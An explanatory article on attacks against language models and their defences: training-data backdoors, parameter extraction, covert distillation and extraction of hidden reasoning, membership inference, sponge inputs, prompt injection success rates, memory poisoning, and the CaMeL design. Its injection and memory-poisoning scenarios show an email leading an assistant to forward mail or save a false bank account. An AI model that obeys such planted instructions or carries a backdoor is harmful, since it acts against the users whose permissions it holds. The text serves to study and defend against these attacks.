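Tests of the finished model can also miss backdoors. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests before post-training, against 58.3% for a clean one. The finished agents never issued the harmful command on the standard test of command-line tasks. Further safety training may not remove a backdoor. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors survived safety training.

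Developers can also inspect the model's parameters for backdoors. Microsoft reports that advanced AI agents can identify the abnormal edits its technique makes. This is encouraging for detecting backdoors made by changing a few neurons, but ordinary training on poisoned data changes many parameters slightly and may leave no abnormal edits to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model.

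Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do, since no check on the data or the model is reliable. Whatever triggers the backdoor, their agent has to issue a command before it can do damage. A developer can run the agent in isolation, give it as few permissions as possible and require a person to approve risky commands.

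## Where an attacker can enter after deployment

An attacker who never touched the training data can still attack a finished model through its inputs and outputs. Suppose a company uses an assistant built on a language model to handle its email. An employee asks it to summarize a supplier's email and find the delivery date on the supplier's website. A program combines the developer's instructions, the employee's request, notes saved from earlier conversations and the email into one text, and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request for the web page, the program fetches the page and adds it to the text, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. The program shows the employee the answer and saves a copy in a log.

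An outsider can interfere at six points:

| Opening | What the attacker does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Alters a picture, file or message so that the model misreads it (evasion) | Nothing in the model |
| Fetched material | Hides instructions in an email, web page or file | Whatever the assistant did in response |
| Stored memory | Gets the assistant to save a false note | The note, until somebody deletes it |
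| The answer | Asks many questions and studies the replies | A copy of the model, or knowledge of its training data |
| The computing budget | Sends inputs that take unusually long to process | A larger bill and delays for other users |
| The log | Sends messages that the developer will use for retraining (poisoning) | Changed parameters in the next model |

An attacker who studies the model's replies can ask ordinary questions, and the attack can work even if the model answers all of them correctly.

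### Recovering parameters from answers

Model extraction means copying a model, or part of one, from its outputs. For example, a model might accept two numbers, x₁ and x₂, compute a score s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and return the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The owner keeps the bias, b, and the weights, w₁ and w₂, secret. But anyone who sees p can calculate the score, because s = log(p/(1 − p)).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Score | What the attacker learns |
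|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | w₁ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.231 | −1.2 | w₂ = −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7 |

Three queries are enough to copy this model, and a model of the same kind with 1,000 inputs would take 1,001. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places hardly helps the owner, since the attacker can change the inputs by large amounts between queries. From the rounded probabilities 0.38, 0.82 and 0.23, the attacker would calculate weights of 2.01 and −0.72. Returning only a label gives better protection. The attacker can still find the line that separates the two labels, but can't tell this model from one with a bias of −5 and weights of 20 and −7, which has the same line.

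A large language model has too many layers for this method to recover all of it, but its last layer is linear. That layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a single internal number and the matrix (2, 1, −1), an internal value of 0.5 gives scores of (1, 0.5, −0.5), and a value of 3 gives (6, 3, −3). The scores for every prompt lie on one line, so an attacker who sees only the scores can tell that h is 1 and knows the matrix except for its scale. For a bigger model, the attacker collects scores for more than h prompts and counts the independent directions among them to find h.

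In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For less than $20 they recovered the whole last layer of each, up to an unknown linear mixing of the internal numbers, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The service showed only the few highest-scoring tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose, so the researchers could make each token appear in turn. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. One layer is not enough to run a model, so the result mattered mainly as proof that a commercial service leaked exact parameters.

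### Copying abilities by mass querying

A competitor seldom needs a model's parameters. It can send the model millions of requests and train its own model on the replies. This method is called distillation, and Chi and colleagues used it to train small models on GPT-5-Chat's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. Anthropic objects to companies that do it covertly and against its terms of service. It accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

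The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes campaigns to seven laboratories in China. It counts over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, and over 23 million by Moonshot in the same months. Also in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on Chinese copying campaigns. It names six companies and says that they drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

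Anthropic can see its own traffic, but it also has a commercial interest in the accusation. The advisory is imprecise about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much a copier gained. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a copy's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs obtained and the computing power available for training.

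The replies most valuable to copiers contain the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer. Developers often hide this text or show only a summary, so copiers look for ways to extract it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the answer. Another laboratory sent over 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Claude returns a coded reference to its hidden reasoning so that a later request can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, begun in July, that also extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating interactions with the model, without breaking encryption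 or entering a database.

Some of the copied exchanges began with people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that, in ten days, Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests contained internal code and working passwords from several large companies.

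Developers report that their defences now work much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's service now discards the hidden reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and a classifier checks for reasoning in the text the model sends to outside tools. O'Shei objects that paying customers need the reasoning too, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

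It is less clear that hiding the exact reasoning prevents copying. In OpenAI's experiments, models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries, after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple attacks using data easily available from current services improved a copy's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden text. Some defences that looked effective straight after distillation failed once the copier added reinforcement learning. The results may differ because OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, while a real competitor has no reason to limit it.

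Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences covering whole batches of requests could work better. The three agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their replies to those accounts. This would make the copied data less useful, but honest heavy users mistaken for copiers would also get altered replies.

### Finding out what was in the training data

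In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals that they have the disease.

The attack works because training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model tends to be more confident about a record it trained on than about a similar new one. The difference is usually largest for unusual records and for those that appear many times. To exploit this difference, an attacker can train several models with the record and several without. Suppose the loss on the record averages 0.4 in the models that trained on it and 0.9 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 0.5 and the losses follow bell curves, that loss is about 6.5 times (e^1.875) as likely if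 the record was in the training data as if it was not.

This evidence is more convincing if the attacker already had good reason to think the record was in the data. The probability that it was rises to 87% if the record had an even chance beforehand, but to just 0.6% if only one candidate in 1,000 was in the data. When somebody applies an attack that is right on average to a long list of names, most of the people it identifies as being in the data may therefore not be.

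Language models can also reproduce training text outright. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data for about $200 in queries. Matching a reproduced passage to a source gives far stronger evidence that the text was in the training data than a low loss does.

Membership inference is harder to measure on language models than on small image classifiers, as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Web text overlaps so much that membership becomes vague. For example, a model may know the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and Wikipedia without having trained on the book. Researchers also usually can't afford to retrain a large model with and without one document.

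They also need documents that the model certainly did not train on, and most developers do not publish their training data. Some researchers have therefore used text written after training ended. But that text is newer than the training documents, so a program can tell the two groups apart by looking for recent names and dates, without consulting the model. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr examined eight published test sets in 2024 and found that simple programs of this kind did better than the best membership attacks. The reported success of those attacks was therefore not evidence that the models had leaked anything.

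A developer can limit how much a model leaks about individual training records by using differentially private training, which caps each example's gradient and adds random noise so that no single record changes the model much. This limit applies to any membership attack, but the noise usually lowers accuracy, particularly on the rare cases that most need protecting.

### Inputs that waste computation

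The time a language model takes depends on the number of tokens it reads and writes. A thousand characters of ordinary English might make 250 tokens, while a thousand characters of rare symbols might make 1,000, because the vocabulary has single tokens only for common words. With four times as many tokens, the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones does about 16 times as much work. Long answers also take longer, since each new token needs another pass through the model.

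In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues searched for inputs that make a model use more energy or take longer to respond, which they called sponge examples. Their inputs raised the energy use of vision and language models by a factor of 10 to 200, and one increased the response time of Microsoft's online translator from about a millisecond to six seconds. An attacker can waste more computation on models that reason at length before answering. In 2025, Abhinav Kumar and colleagues hid irrelevant puzzles in web pages that such a model would consult. The model worked on the puzzles, using up to 46 times the normal amount of reasoning in one test, but still answered the user's question correctly, so the user had little reason to suspect an attack.

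A cap on tokens per request limits the loss and, unlike most defences against evasion, works without recognizing the attack. But the provider has to set the cap high enough for honest users with hard questions, and an attacker can send many requests that each stay just below it.

### Instructions hidden in data

Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will process. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the developer's and user's words priority. But that priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the way the model processes text enforces it. If the email contains, for example, a request for the assistant to forward other messages, the model may treat it as a command.

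Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name could never run as a command. Current language models don't separate the two, which is why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model, according to SuperAlign. OpenAI has made a similar admission.

The attacker only needs a way to put text where the assistant will read it, and doesn't need gradients or an account with the provider. The assistant then acts with the employee's permissions. An email containing instructions can lead to a series of actions that the company's computers accept as the employee's, whereas an adversarial picture of a stop sign produces one wrong label.

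The keywords of NIST's November 2026 draft, by Hamin and colleagues, list four broad classes of attack on AI systems in general: evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse. All four can affect the mail assistant. An attacker might disguise a malicious attachment as a harmless one, plant false documents in the files the assistant searches, make it reveal the employee's mail, or use its account to send fraudulent messages. Prompt injection can serve any of these purposes, so a developer who counts injections also needs to find out what each one allowed the attacker to do.

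### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers published far more measurements in 2026 than before. Most of these measurements, including those in The Decoder, VentureBeat and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), come from the system cards that accompany the developers' models. The Gray Swan test in the table comes from an outside security firm.

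| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, before safeguards engaged | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed directly into the chat | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in outside material | 3.77% |
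| GPT-5.6 Terra | Instructions hidden in outside material | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Instructions hidden in outside material | 2.94% |

The two Gray Swan figures are the clearest sign of progress because the test and the number of attempts are the same. The system card Anthropic released with Mythos 5 described its 2.6% as the best result yet on this test, and Opus 5 then lowered the figure slightly to 2.0%. The fall from 31% to zero for browser agents is harder to interpret because part of it may come from safeguards in the surrounding software rather than from Opus 5 being a newer model.

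A small attack success rate could also produce zero successes in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose at random, so even that figure is of little use for estimating the risk from someone who keeps working on one target.

Repeated attempts matter for the GPT-5.6 figures too. If each hidden instruction had an independent 3.77% chance of succeeding against Sol, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed more than half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an instruction that fails in one wording will often fail in similar ones. The success rate after a stated number of attempts is therefore more informative than a single average. VentureBeat found that developers differ widely in what they report. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic published results for up to 200 attempts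 in some tests. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

### When the assistant remembers

The effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but memory poisoning lasts longer because the attacker gets the assistant to save something it will read again. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

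Suppose the supplier's email leads the assistant to save a note that the supplier has changed its bank account. The employee reads the summary, sees nothing odd and closes the conversation. Three weeks later, a colleague asks the assistant to prepare a payment. The program retrieves the note and adds it to the new request, and the assistant fills in the attacker's account number. The colleague never saw the email, and the note now looks like something the company told the assistant.

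The effect resembles that of poisoned training data, but the model's parameters have not changed, so deleting the note fixes the problem completely. The difficulty is finding the note. A developer can make that easier by storing the origin of every note and by having the assistant ask the user before it saves anything from an outside message. A stored origin would have shown the colleague that the account number came from an email.

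### Whether research is making progress

Rando and colleagues use membership inference as one of six cases to argue that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models. They say another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

Rando and colleagues compare attacks on language models with image attacks that can change each pixel by at most 8/255 and succeed if the model gives a wrong label. Even the image problem remains largely unsolved. With language models, researchers often want to prevent "harmful" answers, but "harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on the input like 8/255, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever input produced it. Rando and colleagues grant that prompt injection is somewhat easier to define, since a researcher can check whether an agent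 sent a forbidden email. But the attacker can write anything, in any document the agent reads, and spread the attack over several steps.

The problems are harder to solve because text is discrete, which makes gradients less useful. Rando and colleagues point out that people still find stronger attacks than programs do, by inventing characters for the model to play or by persuading it over several messages. Developers therefore train mainly against attacks they already know. The comparison between people and programs is based on work from 2024 and may be becoming outdated, since OpenAI generated the direct attacks on GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model built for the purpose.

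Evaluations are less reliable because researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through everything the judge misses. Companies also change their systems without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

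Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real attackers. This is a good reply to any suggestion that the field chose badly, but success remains just as difficult to measure. Another view is that preventing a forbidden answer should be simpler than classifying pictures, since a model must never give instructions for explosives, whereas a classifier has to decide which pictures show cats. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, so it is difficult even to define what the model must never do.

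Other researchers hold that several imperfect layers of protection may reduce failures enough, or that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test defences that are complicated and secret. They also accept that models may have become more resistant on average, but deny that the worst case has improved much.

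The 2026 measurements fit that distinction. Opus 5 resists the attacks in the Gray Swan test better than Opus 4.8 did, which is progress for users who meet attacks of that kind. The test does not show what a skilled attacker with unlimited attempts could do, and the defences that failed against adaptive attackers in 2025 are a reason for caution. "No progress" is therefore too strong a description of the products, though it is more defensible when applied to what anyone can guarantee about them. Rando and colleagues want researchers to state whether a paper demonstrates a real vulnerability or advances scientific understanding. For papers meant to advance understanding, they recommend smaller, formally defined problems, even if those also prove hard.

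### Changing the model or limiting the system

A developer can train the model on known attacks or add a classifier that looks for suspicious text. Either method can lower the share of injections that succeed while leaving the assistant as useful as before on most requests, but both can fail on an attack that differs from the known ones. If 10,000 hostile emails arrive and 1% succeed, the attacker takes control of the assistant 100 times.

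Limiting the system reduces what the attacker gains from those 100 successes. If the assistant can read mail but cannot send anything outside the company, an instruction to forward the mail to a stranger fails even if it fools the model completely. The programmer Simon Willison has warned about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these blocks the simplest way to steal data. However, a ban on outside mail also prevents the assistant from answering suppliers.

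In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a finer kind of limit, a system called CaMeL:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed.
2. A separate model reads the email or web page and extracts facts from it, but cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against rules before carrying it out.

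Text in the email can make the second model extract a wrong delivery date, but it cannot add a step that forwards the employee's mail. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The seven-point drop is small given the guarantee, but CaMeL works poorly for some requests, such as asking the assistant to do whatever the email says, because the steps then have to come from the untrusted text. CaMeL also does not prevent a false summary, because producing one requires no forbidden action.

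Requiring a person to approve risky actions covers some of these cases, as long as requests are rare enough for people to read them. Developers can also combine limits with a better model, since each makes up for some of the other's failures, and keep revising both. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI.

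Limiting the actions a model can take does little against extraction and membership inference, because these attacks need only the model's ordinary answers. To defend against them, the owner can reduce the detail in each answer, limit how many answers each customer receives, or train the model so that its answers depend less on any single record. Each of these defenses also makes the service somewhat worse for customers.
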